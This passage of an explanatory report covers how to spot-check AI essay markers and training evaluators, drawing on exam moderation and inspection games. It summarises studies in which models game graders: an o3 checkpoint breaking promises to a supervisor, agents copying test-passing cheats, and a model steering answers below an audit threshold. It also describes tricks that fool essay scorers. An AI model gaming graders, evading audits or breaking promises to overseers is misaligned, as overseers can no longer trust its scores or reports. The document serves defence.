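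When the operator cannot tell which decisions are wrong, or the AI's order is unreliable, the safest course is to withdraw everything since the last passed check and mark it again. Boards have a similar rule. In the on-screen system that Sykes and colleagues describe, every twentieth script is a seed. If an examiner marks a seed unacceptably, the team leader can review the last 20 scripts and ask the examiner to re-mark them.

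Withdrawing decisions back to the last passed check is enough only if that check would probably have caught the fault. Suppose people check 50 random decisions each evening, and the AI has a fault that spoils 2% of its decisions. Each check will miss the fault 36% of the time. If the checks on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday were clean and Thursday's failed, the fault could easily have been there on Wednesday. A fault present on all three earlier days would escape every check only about 5% of the time, so the operator should withdraw the decisions made since Monday's check.

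With an AI evaluator, the operator can often narrow down when a fault began. If each day's version of the model and its instructions still exists, the operator can run them all on a few of the wrongly marked answers and see when the fault first appears. An exam board can't run this test on a human examiner, who can't go back to marking exactly as they did on an earlier day.

After issuing results, WJEC corrected only the grades that were too low, which is humane when a student may have taken up a place because of a grade. But a benchmark score should be corrected whether it is too high or too low. If an AI evaluator wrongly approved dangerous medical advice, leaving the approval in place to avoid disruption would be indefensible.

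### When the scores have already trained a model

Re-marking an exam script gives the candidate the correct mark, but correcting a faulty evaluator's stored scores does not change a model already trained on them. Re-scoring the old answers and training on them again may not be enough either, because the faulty scores also influenced which answers the model wrote.

The damage an error does in training depends on its type. Many training methods compare several answers to the same prompt, so adding two marks to every answer may do no harm, because the extra marks cancel out. An extra mark given only for a confident tone does not cancel out, because it can change which answer wins. Such an error can matter a great deal in training even if it barely changes a benchmark average.

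The operator should first find out what the model learned. One way is to give the same prompts to the current model and to a copy saved before the fault began, and have people mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the evaluator rewarded confidence, the prompts should include questions that the model cannot answer, since unjustified confidence does the most harm there.

If the habit is serious, the most thorough remedy is to return to the saved copy and repeat the training with a repaired evaluator. This discards all the training since then, but it removes the influence of the faulty scores. Continuing from the current model with a repaired evaluator takes less training and may be enough for a mild habit. But the habit may disappear on the kinds of prompt used in the new training and survive on others, so people need to test the model on prompts unlike those used in training.

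The operator can go back to an earlier version of the model only if it has kept a suitable copy. If it saves a copy at every human check, along with the scores and the version of the evaluator that gave them, it can also use the look-back rule to decide where to restart training. An operator who has no clean copy and cannot train the habit away may have to withdraw the model or restrict it to uses where the habit does little harm.

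## What changes when someone deliberately targets the AI marker

The faults described so far were mostly accidents, but people also push marks up on purpose. Exam boards know this from coursework, because teachers gain when their pupils do well. Most of OCR's adjustments in 2012 lowered marks, and Gill finds such generous marking unsurprising, since teachers want their students to succeed. Many of these teachers were probably hopeful rather than dishonest, but we can't tell which from the figures.

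Moderators find this kind of generosity easily because it usually affects all of a centre's marks, so even a small sample will show it. Since it stays within one centre, the board can correct it without changing any other centre's marks.

### Coursework marks at the grade C boundary

Teachers can also aim more precisely. In 2012 they marked the coursework that made up 60% of the new English GCSE, and league tables ranked schools by the share of pupils with five grades of C or better, including English and maths (The Independent, *Damning report reveals GCSE marking scandal*). When that summer's results varied unexpectedly between schools, the regulator, Ofqual, interviewed leaders and teachers from more than 100 schools for *GCSE English 2012* (2012).

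Public Sector Executive, a trade magazine, reported that some schools had used pupils' earlier exam marks and the January grade boundaries to work out exactly what coursework score each pupil needed. Hardman, writing in the Spectator, described large clusters of pupils at the marks needed for a C. Because the boundaries rose in the summer, pupils whose schools had aimed for a C missed it.

A school leaders' association called the claims an insult. A cluster doesn't prove that anyone marked dishonestly, since a teacher might have coached pupils until their work deserved the target mark. But re-marking a sample would be a poor way to find out. If a teacher gives two extra marks out of 40 to each of the ten pupils just below a C, every one of those pupils' marks is still within a two-mark tolerance, and the pattern is visible only in the marks of the whole group.

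### Three inflated answers in a hundred

A weakness in an AI marker can gain the few people who know about it far more than two marks. The table compares a teacher who adds three marks to all 100 answers with an AI marker that three out of 100 candidates have learned to exploit, gaining 20 marks each.

| | Generous teacher | Targeted error |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated answers | 100, by 3 marks each | 3, by 20 marks each |
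| Rise in the average mark | 3 | 0.6 |
| Chance that a random sample of 10 includes an inflated answer | 100% | 27% |
| Result of taking the average error off every mark | All marks correct | Three marks still 19.4 too high, 97 marks 0.6 too low |

With a tolerance of two marks on the average, the teacher fails and the AI passes. The probability that a random sample of ten misses all three inflated answers is (90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98), or about 73%, so the sample finds at least one about 27% of the time. People would have to check 63 of the 100 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

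Finding one of the three inflated marks may not help much either, because the other two will stand if the moderator treats it as an outlier. If the ten highest marks each earn a scholarship, up to three of the ten could go to the wrong people even though the average error looks very small.

Targeted errors also cluster where there is most to gain. People have little reason to take a risk for an extra mark that won't change their grade, but many might take one for a university place or a visa. An accidental fault, such as the one over quotation marks in Massachusetts, occurs regardless of what the candidate stands to gain.

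People who exploit an AI marker also adapt to the checks on it. If 100 candidates use a trick that checks catch 80% of the time, and the next year 100 candidates use one that checks catch 10% of the time, the operator will record about 80 cases and then about 10, and may conclude that the problem has nearly gone away. The earlier formula for finding rare errors still works for the day of a random check, but a clean result is much weaker evidence about the following month.

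Finally, candidates can exploit a weakness in an AI marker wherever the same model marks. A trick that fools one human examiner in 500 is unlikely to help a candidate who can't choose the examiner, but a trick that fools the only AI marker works for everyone who reads about it online.

### Attackers, candidates and trained models

An outside attacker wants the marker to fail, perhaps to sell guaranteed results or to embarrass an exam board, and may not even be taking the exam. A candidate who games the mark scheme wants one good mark and gets it by writing for the marker instead of answering the question well. A model in training may learn to exploit the marker without any intent to, because training reinforces answers that scored highly by mistake.

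Intent varies a lot, even among candidates. Hughes and Clesham (2024), in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, describe gaming as a spectrum and avoid calling it "cheating". For example, some people taking the Pearson Test of English imitate a British accent because someone has told them that the scoring system prefers it. This is bad advice and may not raise their scores.

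Whether the targeting is intentional matters most when the operator decides how to respond. The threat of disqualification may deter a candidate, and possibly an attacker, but it has no effect on a training procedure, which will keep finding the evaluator's mistakes as long as they increase the reward. Intent doesn't matter when measuring the marker's accuracy, because an undeserved 20 marks is an error of 20 marks whoever caused it.

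### Essays that suit the machine

Automated essay markers learn which features go with good marks, usually from essays that people wrote for human readers. If the writers change, those features may no longer predict the marks a human would give. The testing organisation ETS has an engine, e-rater, that scores essays on features such as grammar, organisation and vocabulary. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, reports that e-rater gave AI-generated essays higher scores than human raters did. The underlying study, *AI-generated Essays* (2024), attributes the difference to the essays' combination of almost flawless language and shallow content.

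Nobody wrote those essays to fool e-rater. In the human essays it learned from, good grammar and good reasoning tended to occur together, but AI writing can have good grammar without good reasoning. Hao says the result does not mean e-rater is flawed, only that some of the assumptions behind it no longer hold. That is a fair account of the cause, but it does not help an honest candidate who loses a place to someone with a fluent but empty essay.

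AI markers have also given high scores to deliberate nonsense. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor used a program to produce 106,239 meaningless essays. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, on scales that went no higher than 6. The 2016 version was somewhat stricter but still scored them far too high.

Cahill and colleagues then trained a detector that, in a test, caught all 21,851 nonsense essays and flagged none of the 19,409 genuine ones. On 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged fewer than 100, and human raters had scored all but one of those at 1 or below, or rejected them as unscorable. The weakness was real, but there is little sign that candidates were using it, and nobody is likely to produce a whole nonsense essay from memory in an exam. The detector also learned from the output of only one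 program, and Cahill and colleagues leave open whether it would notice an essay with a few nonsensical passages.

A review of earlier work describes a 2001 study in which ETS invited experts to write essays that e-rater would misjudge. The experts found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low. A 2014 study of a simpler strategy was more reassuring, as 80% to 90% of scores did not change. Another 2014 study compared three engines and found that their vulnerability differed greatly and could not be predicted from their design alone.

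Newer AI markers can be easier to fool than older ones. Williamson cites a comparison in which engines based on BERT, a neural language model, over-rewarded some nonsensical and off-topic writing more than an older feature-based engine did. In the same working paper, Williamson quotes 2012 guidance warning that students are "very likely to adapt" once they know that a machine will mark their work. If developers validate a marker on essays that candidates wrote for human examiners, the accuracy they measure may therefore not last through the first year of live use.

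Students can adapt to the marking system without using any trick. Williamson suggests that they might learn to write in a bland or flowery style because the system rewards it. Even if every mark looked plausible, they would have spent their time on something the exam was never meant to teach.

### Memorised answers in the Pearson Test of English

The Pearson Test of English, which people take to qualify for university, work or migration, is scored mainly by AI. Some test takers memorise a ready-made answer and fit it to whatever question appears. Hughes and Clesham call this by far the most common form of gaming on the test. In 2022 Pearson introduced automatic detection, and any answer classified as gamed with enough confidence scored zero.

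*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of such a system on 106 essays, 55 of which human experts had judged to rely heavily on memorised text. The system found 32 of these (58%) and wrongly flagged none of the other 51 essays. That is a sensible balance when a wrong accusation could lead to a visa refusal, but the system missed 23 of the essays the experts had identified.

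After Pearson released the first version, its detection rate fell steadily. The researchers suspected that candidates had switched to new material, and found confirmation in recent answers and on social media. Each new release brought a jump in detections, followed by another decline as word spread. Anyone who saw only the falling rate could have thought that candidates were giving up. Pearson withheld the percentages and dates, so outsiders can't tell how common the practice is.

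The detector seems to have improved some of the advice candidates get. Online videos increasingly tell them that memorised text alone won't earn a high score and that they need to address the question in correct English. Samant and colleagues are pleased about this, though it is an impression rather than a measurement.

Human checkers find gamed answers hard to spot. In Pearson's validation study, two raters working independently agreed on whether an answer was gamed for 76.5% of 2,000 essays and 82.3% of 1,000 spoken answers. One reason is that a memorised answer can look good on its own. Raters tend to give the first one the benefit of the doubt and become suspicious only after seeing nearly the same words several times. A checker who reads ten random essays may therefore miss a gamed one among them.

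That weakens the reference mark as well as the sample. Among the 1,530 essays on which the two raters agreed, the system flagged 16 that both had passed. Pearson's researchers reviewed these 16 and decided that the system was right about all of them. They may well have been correct, since all 16 contained a lot of known memorised text. But they knew that the system had flagged these essays, so the check was not blind, and they did not describe a similar review of essays that both the raters and the system had passed.

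Manipulation costs exam providers money even when it fails. Pearson (2025) automated most of the scoring, then announced that human experts would work alongside the AI to detect copied or unoriginal answers.

### Models that learn to please a grader

Training can concentrate an evaluator's mistakes without anyone intending it. Suppose an evaluator gives undeserved full marks to one answer in 100, at random, and never gives full marks otherwise. If the model writes 16 answers to each prompt and training favours the one with the highest score, the favoured answer will have undeserved full marks whenever at least one of the 16 does, which happens 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, of the time. People who check a random sample of all the scored answers will correctly report an error rate of about 1%, but about 15% of the answers the model learns most from will be wrongly scored.

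A model may also learn, more generally, to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards the right thing, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend.

To separate them, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained each copy on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

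grader gap = how often the model does X when it believes the grader wants X − how often it does X when it believes the grader wants the opposite.

In both cases, the leaders want the opposite of what the grader wants. A single copy would not be enough, because reading many documents about X might make X more common for other reasons.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports results from tests on checkpoints (copies saved during training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 model. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish the task without that tool.

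| Promises broken | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint kept its promise nine times in ten when it believed honesty was to its advantage, so a tester who saw only that condition would have called it trustworthy.

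The gap also grew during training on average across 14 coding tests, most of which concerned harmless matters of programming style. The trend was stronger on some tests than others. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against company leaders and left out the grader. The model had become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than simply more obedient.

Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tests. The model's average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second model trained to cheat changed far less.

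These experiments give strong evidence of cause and effect, since the two copies differed only in what they had read. It is less clear how far the numbers apply elsewhere. The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the 87% does not describe the product people used. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general, and the earlier checkpoint broke fewer promises than usual after reading either set.

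Reading a model's written reasoning would catch only some of this behaviour. In tests designed to tempt them, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray note implied that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

A reward-seeking model behaves well wherever the evaluator judges well, so its bad answers are concentrated where the evaluator is wrong. Spot-checks may miss these answers because they can be a tiny part of a random sample.

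### How well current AI markers resist

There is also good evidence that recent AI markers withstand much of what fooled older ones. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, studied a scoring system built on GPT-5-series models. The system gives scores of 1 to 5 to short answers about how to handle situations at work or college. They altered 545 answers in several ways and had the system score them again.

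| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Text repeated | 2.82 |
| Name of the skill being tested added | 3.09 |
| Scenario restated | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added | 3.28 |

Repetition lowered scores here, although it had raised them by an average of 0.93 points, on a scale from 1 to 6, in an earlier study of a different kind of neural marker. Padding made practically no difference, and the system heavily penalised answers to the wrong question. Only the stock sentence raised scores, and it did so slightly.

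Walsh and Ivan work for the company that developed the system. They chose their changes in advance, while real candidates can keep trying until something works. The averages could also hide large gains for a few answers, as in the 100-answer example, where three gains of 20 raised the average by only 0.6. With the stock sentence, scores rose and became less spread out, which suggests that weak answers may have gained more than strong ones.

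On ordinary scripts, the best AI markers can now agree with people more closely than people agree with each other. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compared 171 AI set-ups on a university computer science exam that 570 students took. The best was off by an average of 1.64 marks out of 35, while two human graders differed by 2.61.

But this accuracy can be fragile. When the researchers added a short passage to the instructions asking for strict marking, 14 of the 17 models with publicly available weights were off by eight marks or more, and three stopped marking altogether. A little extra training on about 3,900 marked examples almost removed the problem in five small models. Their average error then moved by no more than 0.32 marks under three harsh sets of instructions. Those examples came from the study's two exams, so an operator with a new exam would have to test again.

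## Designing spot-checks against deliberate targeting

The operator of an AI marker should assume that it has undiscovered weaknesses and that someone is looking for them, however well it resists the known tricks. Spot-checks should make cheating not worth the risk for anyone a penalty can deter, and they should still detect cheating by everyone else.

### The inspection game

Researchers developed a model of this situation, the inspection game, in the 1960s while planning arms control inspections. In the game, an inspector who cannot check everything faces someone who may gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the model's uses, from disarmament to auditing and pollution control. The paper starts from an ordinary statistical test, then allows for the inspected person manipulating the data.

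Suppose a candidate who cheats gains g if nobody notices and loses F if somebody does, both compared with answering honestly. People check a share p of the answers, and a check reveals a cheat with probability d, so the overall chance of detection is pd. On average, cheating brings

(1 − pd) × g − pd × F.

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when

pd > g/(g + F).

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a state that might break a treaty.

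With g = 1 and F = 9, pd must exceed 10%. A checker who notices every cheat has to check just over 10% of answers, and one who notices only half has to check over 20%. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults, so the chance of catching any given fault is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. If the fault stays in place, the chance of catching it rises to 69% over three yearly audits, but a candidate who takes an exam once faces only one audit.

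Punishing honest candidates by mistake weakens deterrence, because honesty then carries a risk too. If 2% of honest candidates wrongly lose 9, honest candidates lose 0.18 on average, and pd has to exceed 11.8% instead of 10%.

The inspector's incentives can also weaken the checks. Avenhaus describes a complaint by Munich's city treasurer in 1997 that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. But if they had checked every passenger, everyone would have bought a ticket and there would have been no fines. An operator whose checks keep finding nothing will likewise be tempted to cut them, although the checks may be why there is nothing to find. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem in a game between an AI that answers questions and an AI that audits it. Heavier penalties discourage bad answers, which gives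 the auditor less reason to audit.

One remedy is to commit to a checking rate and announce it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies a version of the game in which an inspector has a few inspections to spread over many periods. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other party obeys the rules while inspections remain. Cheating is safe once they run out, so an operator should not let anyone see how many checks are left.

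### Penalties for candidates and for models

An exam board can disqualify a candidate, who then loses the marks earned honestly as well as those gained by cheating. That makes F large for a good candidate but very small for one who expected to fail anyway. The board also can't punish behaviour that its rules allow, such as writing in a flowery style because the AI seems to give it higher marks.

If F = 0, the average gain from cheating is (1 − pd) × g, which stays above zero, so spot-checks won't deter cheating unless they catch every cheat. A model in training that cannot do a task honestly is in this position, because a detected cheat and an honest attempt would both score zero. If the model can do the task honestly 40% of the time, it gives up an average score of 0.4 by cheating. Cheating earns 1 − pd on average, so pd must exceed 60% to deter it.

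Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely. A cheat that usually earns more reward than an honest attempt will tend to become more common, even if the model has not worked any of this out.

Developers can penalize a model by taking away reward. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tried this on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, very small by current standards. An AI evaluator scored the model's answers during training. When an answer was audited, the average score from two stronger evaluators replaced the original. If the original score was too far above that average, the audit also deducted a fine in proportion to the excess. In the three main conditions, the audit rate multiplied by the fine rate was always 1. The last column shows how often AI judges preferred the final model's answers to those it gave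 before this training.

| Answers audited | Fine rate | Judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5% | None | 68.0% |

Rare, severe audits barely helped, although the inspection game predicts roughly equal deterrence from the three fines. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to noise, since a few heavily fined answers dominated each training update. The fine itself also seems to matter, because auditing 5% of answers improved the result by about four points with a fine and just over one point without it.

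People could hardly run audits this large. Each training run scored 307,200 answers, so a 20% audit took about 61,000 checks, which would take people about 3,000 hours at three minutes each. Detection was also perfect by construction, because the experiment treated the stronger evaluators as correct.

### A rejected cheat can still spread

Catching one agent cheating may not even discourage the next. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report a task if it was impossible. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code.

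In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and the record showed its verdicts. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, 34% cheated too, compared with 7% when the same model worked alone. In another experiment, agents saw a cheat that the system had accepted, and 96% copied it. With an added note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68% still copied it.

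These results are strong evidence against relying on deterrence, at least for some models. The agents risked little by cheating, because correct code would also have failed the faulty test. Even a rejected cheat also showed them how to cheat. But Vaid did not train the agents, so the experiments show the effect of an example and a warning, not of fines during training. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

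*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports a similar limit in a simulated society of AI agents. Even when proof of an offence was certain, deterrence reduced offences by the other agents but did not change the main offender's behaviour.

An operator should therefore judge checks on a model mainly by what they find. It also seems wise to keep detected cheats out of any record that other agents read, although Vaid leaves it to future research to test whether this stops cheating from spreading.

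### Lock the decisions, then draw the sample

Nobody who might gain from a false mark should know which marks people will check until it is too late to change them. Exam boards already follow this rule for coursework. The operator of an AI marker can store every decision and publish a hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single mark. A public lottery held afterwards can supply the random number that selects the sample.

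The main drawback of locking marks before checking them is delay, because results have to wait if the operator wants to correct them before release. In training, the developer can lock and check one batch of scores at a time. The lock protects only the stored marks. If the system sends candidates different marks, the check will miss the change, so someone should compare a few result slips with the stored marks.

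A sample can also be partly predictable. Moderators always see the pieces with a centre's highest and lowest marks, so a dishonest teacher could mark those carefully and inflate some of the others. Similarly, Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers in Munich often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

The person who draws the sample should not benefit from a clean result. In one part of the *Guardrails Between Agents* simulation, a central host judged complaints, and the organisation running it cheated. The host upheld none of 42 complaints against its own agents and all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The other agents could have proposed removing the cheating organisation's agents, but none did. A company that sells an AI marker and also spot-checks it has a similar conflict of interest.

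### A random floor under risk-based checks

Checking suspicious decisions is efficient until people learn what looks suspicious. A random floor gives every decision some chance of being checked, whatever its risk score. The random tenth in Texas is such a floor for most answers. Most of these random checks will find nothing, which makes the floor easy to cut when budgets are tight.

Wang and colleagues found a first sign that a model can learn to stay out of a targeted sample. In one condition, they audited an answer whenever the main evaluator's score exceeded another evaluator's by a set amount. There were 3.7% more answers than expected just below that limit, compared with 0.1% more under random audits, a difference barely small enough to be due to chance. The share of answers selected for targeted audits also grew from 5% to 8.2% as the model changed, and each targeted audit did no more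 good than a random one.

False alarms also make targeting less efficient. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) argues that when there are too few people to review what an AI flags, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. If 100 of 5,000 flagged answers are real cheats, reviewers who check 300 at random will see only about six of them.

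Ameur and colleagues combine the two approaches by setting a minimum checking probability for every decision and adding checks where the human verdict is hard to predict. Above the minimum, the probability is proportional to the standard deviation of that verdict. If people would accept half the answers of one kind, the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5. If they would accept 2% of another kind, it is √(0.02 × 0.98), or 0.14, so the first kind gets about 3.6 times as many checks.

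Checking some answers more often than others can improve precision only slightly. In one simulation, checking everything at the same rate gave a variance only about 8% higher than the best possible allocation. Someone may also manipulate the predictions used to choose what to check, making a bad answer look like a certain pass. An operator who expects targeting can therefore set a high minimum rate of random checks for all answers without losing much precision.

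### More checks where a false pass is worth more

The inspection game also shows how to spread checks over decisions with different stakes. In the table, the penalty stays at 9 while the gain from undetected cheating varies.

| Gain | Detection (pd) must exceed | Share to check if checkers notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Over 20% |
| 3 | 25% | Over 50% |
| 9 | 50% | Even 100% is not quite enough |

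When the gain from cheating is as large as the penalty, more checking alone can't deter cheats, so the operator needs better checkers or a heavier penalty. Avenhaus mentions a related result in arms control, that inspectors should check most where violations are most profitable, which is also where violations concentrate.

Before issuing results, the International Baccalaureate re-marks work whose grades seem too low. Value-weighted checking instead covers passes where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as those that win a scholarship or support a visa application. Candidates who receive such a pass by mistake have no reason to complain.

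Checking the high-value group more often leaves fewer checks for everyone else. It can also fail if candidates know exactly where that group begins, because they can aim just below the threshold. The minimum rate of random checks offers some protection, and the operator can raise the checking rate gradually with the stakes instead of all at once at a fixed threshold.

### Seeds that contain known tricks

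Exam boards use ordinary answers as seeds. An operator can also make seeds by taking essays with agreed marks and adding a memorised passage, a stock sentence or an instruction addressed to the AI. If the AI's mark goes up although the essay is no better, the trick works. When a new trick appears online, the operator can turn it into a set of seeds within days.

Preparing these seeds takes skilled people, because someone has to confirm that each edit did not deserve a higher mark. The seeds also need replacing, since a seed is of little use once candidates have seen it or developers have trained the marker on it. Even a new seed shows only whether a trick works on the marker, not how many candidates are using it.

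An AI can help look for tricks that people have missed. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a system in which one model learns to exploit an evaluator and another learns to tell those exploits from genuine answers. The exploits could serve as seeds, but real candidates may discover different ones.

### What to keep secret

Seeds stop working if markers or candidates can recognise them, so some secrecy is necessary. Ofqual measures marking consistency at the four exam boards every year but does not routinely publish the results. In a November 2018 notice, *Opportunities for improving quality of marking*, Ofqual repeated its earlier explanation that publication "might compromise live marking monitoring", but did not say how. A board might, for example, choose easier seeds if the public judged it by the results.

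Sherwood argues for publishing reliability figures every year, because people who rely on grades need to know how reliable they are. Sherwood cites an Ofqual board paper from January 2017, in which the regulator says it can "routinely create" these figures and considers them "informative".

Sherwood has the better argument about old, combined figures. Ofqual has published such figures before, and an average for a whole subject does not identify any seed. If the worry is that seeds are easier to mark than other answers, boards could instead publish results from second marking of randomly chosen answers.

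The operator of an AI marker should keep the seeds, the next sample and the details of any cheating detector secret. It should publish past error rates and the share of decisions that people check, because checks deter only candidates who know about them.

### A second evaluator

A trick that fools one AI evaluator may not fool another. Exam boards get a similar benefit from splitting a script between examiners. Running another AI is cheap, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI judges whose errors were far from independent. Two of the three were built on the same underlying model.

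The benefit also depends on how the operator uses the extra score. When Wang and colleagues trained their model on the lower of two evaluators' scores, judges preferred its answers 61.4% of the time, down from 66.6% without this protection. When disagreement between two evaluators triggered an audit and a fine, the figure rose to 73.1%. Disagreement therefore seems more useful for choosing what to check than as part of the score.

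### Fewer attempts and less feedback

Every scored attempt is a chance to learn what the marker rewards. If each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of revealing a trick, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of finding at least one. Public exams limit this because candidates take a paper once and wait weeks for the result. An online test can restrict resits and report a grade without detailed marks. However, honest candidates then lose feedback that would help them improve, and these restrictions fail if hundreds of candidates share what they learn.

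A training run consists of repeated attempts, which the developer can limit only by stopping sooner or by keeping the model close to its starting point. In one run by Wang and colleagues, quality as judged by the stronger evaluators stopped improving after about 370 of 600 steps, while the original evaluator's scores kept rising. The share of the score gain that the stronger evaluators did not support grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end. The developer could have stopped at step 370 without losing quality, but would have needed another measure of quality to know when to stop.

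### A measure the adversary cannot influence

That measure has to come from outside the evaluator, from someone who supplies correct verdicts on at least some of the answers it accepted. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that nobody can tell from the evaluator's own training record which answers it wrongly accepted. The evaluator can give the same scores when every accepted answer is right as when some are wrong. The training record is then the same in both cases, however detailed it is, so an alarm based on it would go off equally often. The proof assumes that the evaluator doesn't change during training and never rejects a right answer.

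Statistical moderation uses examination marks in this way. The operator of an AI essay marker could compare its marks with the same candidates' results in a supervised exam marked by people. Developers can check programs with hidden tests, and Vaid recommends that a system label code as accepted only after the code passes some. These checks take time to build and may not test quite the same thing as the AI evaluator. A candidate whose marks are much lower in the supervised exam may have cheated on the earlier work or been ill on the day of the exam.

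Using the outside measure in training also compromises it. Because audits had fed the stronger evaluators' scores into training, Wang and colleagues no longer treated those evaluators as neutral and used different ones to judge the final models. A developer should keep at least one measure that never affects the model's reward.

### A plan for 100,000 decisions and 1,000 checks

Suppose an AI marks 100,000 essays, and 2,000 of those marks decide something valuable, such as a scholarship. The operator has capacity for 1,000 human checks, which take about 50 hours at three minutes each.

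| Purpose | Human checks | Drawn from | Inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random floor | 500 | The other 98,000 marks | 0.51% |
| High-value marks | 400 | The 2,000 high-value marks | 20% |
| Seeds with known tricks | 100 | Specially edited essays | Not applicable |

The operator locks all the marks, publishes a hash of them, and then draws both samples at random. Checkers mark the 900 essays blind and in mixed order, so they cannot tell which ones are high-stakes. To make the seeds, staff add each of ten kinds of trick to ten essays, and a checker confirms that none of the edits deserves a higher mark. The AI then marks the edited essays.

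The next table shows the chance of finding at least one wrong mark if checkers notice half of those they meet. It compares the plan with spreading the same 900 checks evenly over all the essays.

| Wrong marks | This plan | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 980 ordinary marks (1%) | 92% | 99% |
| 98 ordinary marks (0.1%) | 22% | 36% |
| 5 ordinary marks | 1% | 2% |
| 40 high-value marks (2%) | 99% | 17% |
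| 5 high-value marks | 41% | 2% |

The plan is somewhat less likely to find ordinary faults but far more likely to find valuable ones. It also measures the AI's average error well. If the differences from the reference marks have a standard deviation of three marks, the weighted estimate has a margin of error of about 0.26 marks.

A clean result can still miss a lot of cheating. It gives 95% confidence only that there are fewer than 29 wrong marks in the high-value group and fewer than about 1,200 among the rest. The seeds are good at revealing serious known weaknesses. Ten seeds have a 97% chance of exposing a trick that works 30% of the time, but only a 40% chance if it works 5% of the time. The plan won't reliably catch a new trick that five candidates use, or one that also fools the human checkers.

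The plan is just about adequate as a deterrent for the high-value marks. Cheating on one of these has a 10% chance of being detected (20% × 0.5), so the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain to deter it. For the other marks, the penalty would have to be about 390 times the gain, and the operator has to hope that few people will cheat for so little.

If a checker finds a manipulated essay, the operator should search all 100,000 essays for the same trick and have people check the remaining 1,600 high-value marks, which takes another 80 hours. AQA likewise asks for more coursework when a sample does not support a fair adjustment. The operator therefore needs checkers in reserve after the first 1,000 checks.

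In a training run, the high-value group would be the answers with the highest scores, because they influence the model most. A 10% chance of losing the reward will not stop a model from learning a trick that works the other 90% of the time. If the checks find such a trick, the developer should pause the run to repair the evaluator.

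## Reviews and appeals as a second way of finding errors

A plan with 1,000 human checks leaves almost all of 100,000 essays unread by humans. But all the candidates look at their own marks, and so do many of their teachers. If they can complain, the operator benefits from a search of every mark that it could not carry out itself, although people complain about only some kinds of error.

### How a school challenges a mark in England

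A student in England who thinks a GCSE or A level mark is wrong has to ask their school or college to challenge it, because exam boards do not accept requests from students. The school can ask for a check for administrative errors, such as marks added up wrongly, or for a review of marking, in which an examiner looks at the script again. For coursework, it can ask for a review of moderation, which uses the same sample of work as the original moderation. AQA typically charged about £40 per review in the late 2010s. Schools pay the fee unless the review finds an error, according to Schools Week's *Pearson faces record £1.3m fine for letting examiners remark own work*.

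Under Ofqual's rules, a reviewer changes a script's mark only to correct an error, which means a mark that no examiner could reasonably have given under the mark scheme. Suppose an essay got 9 out of 15 and the reviewer would have given it 11. The 9 stands if it is defensible, but the reviewer corrects it if the first examiner overlooked the last page. This rule stops candidates who ask for a review from gaining an advantage over those who don't just because the second examiner is more generous. It also means that reviews do not correct for ordinary disagreement between examiners.

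A school that is still unhappy can appeal to the board. The board starts with a preliminary review, and cases the review does not settle can go to a second stage. A school can win an appeal because the board broke its own procedures, even if the mark was right.

### Grades challenged and changed in 2025

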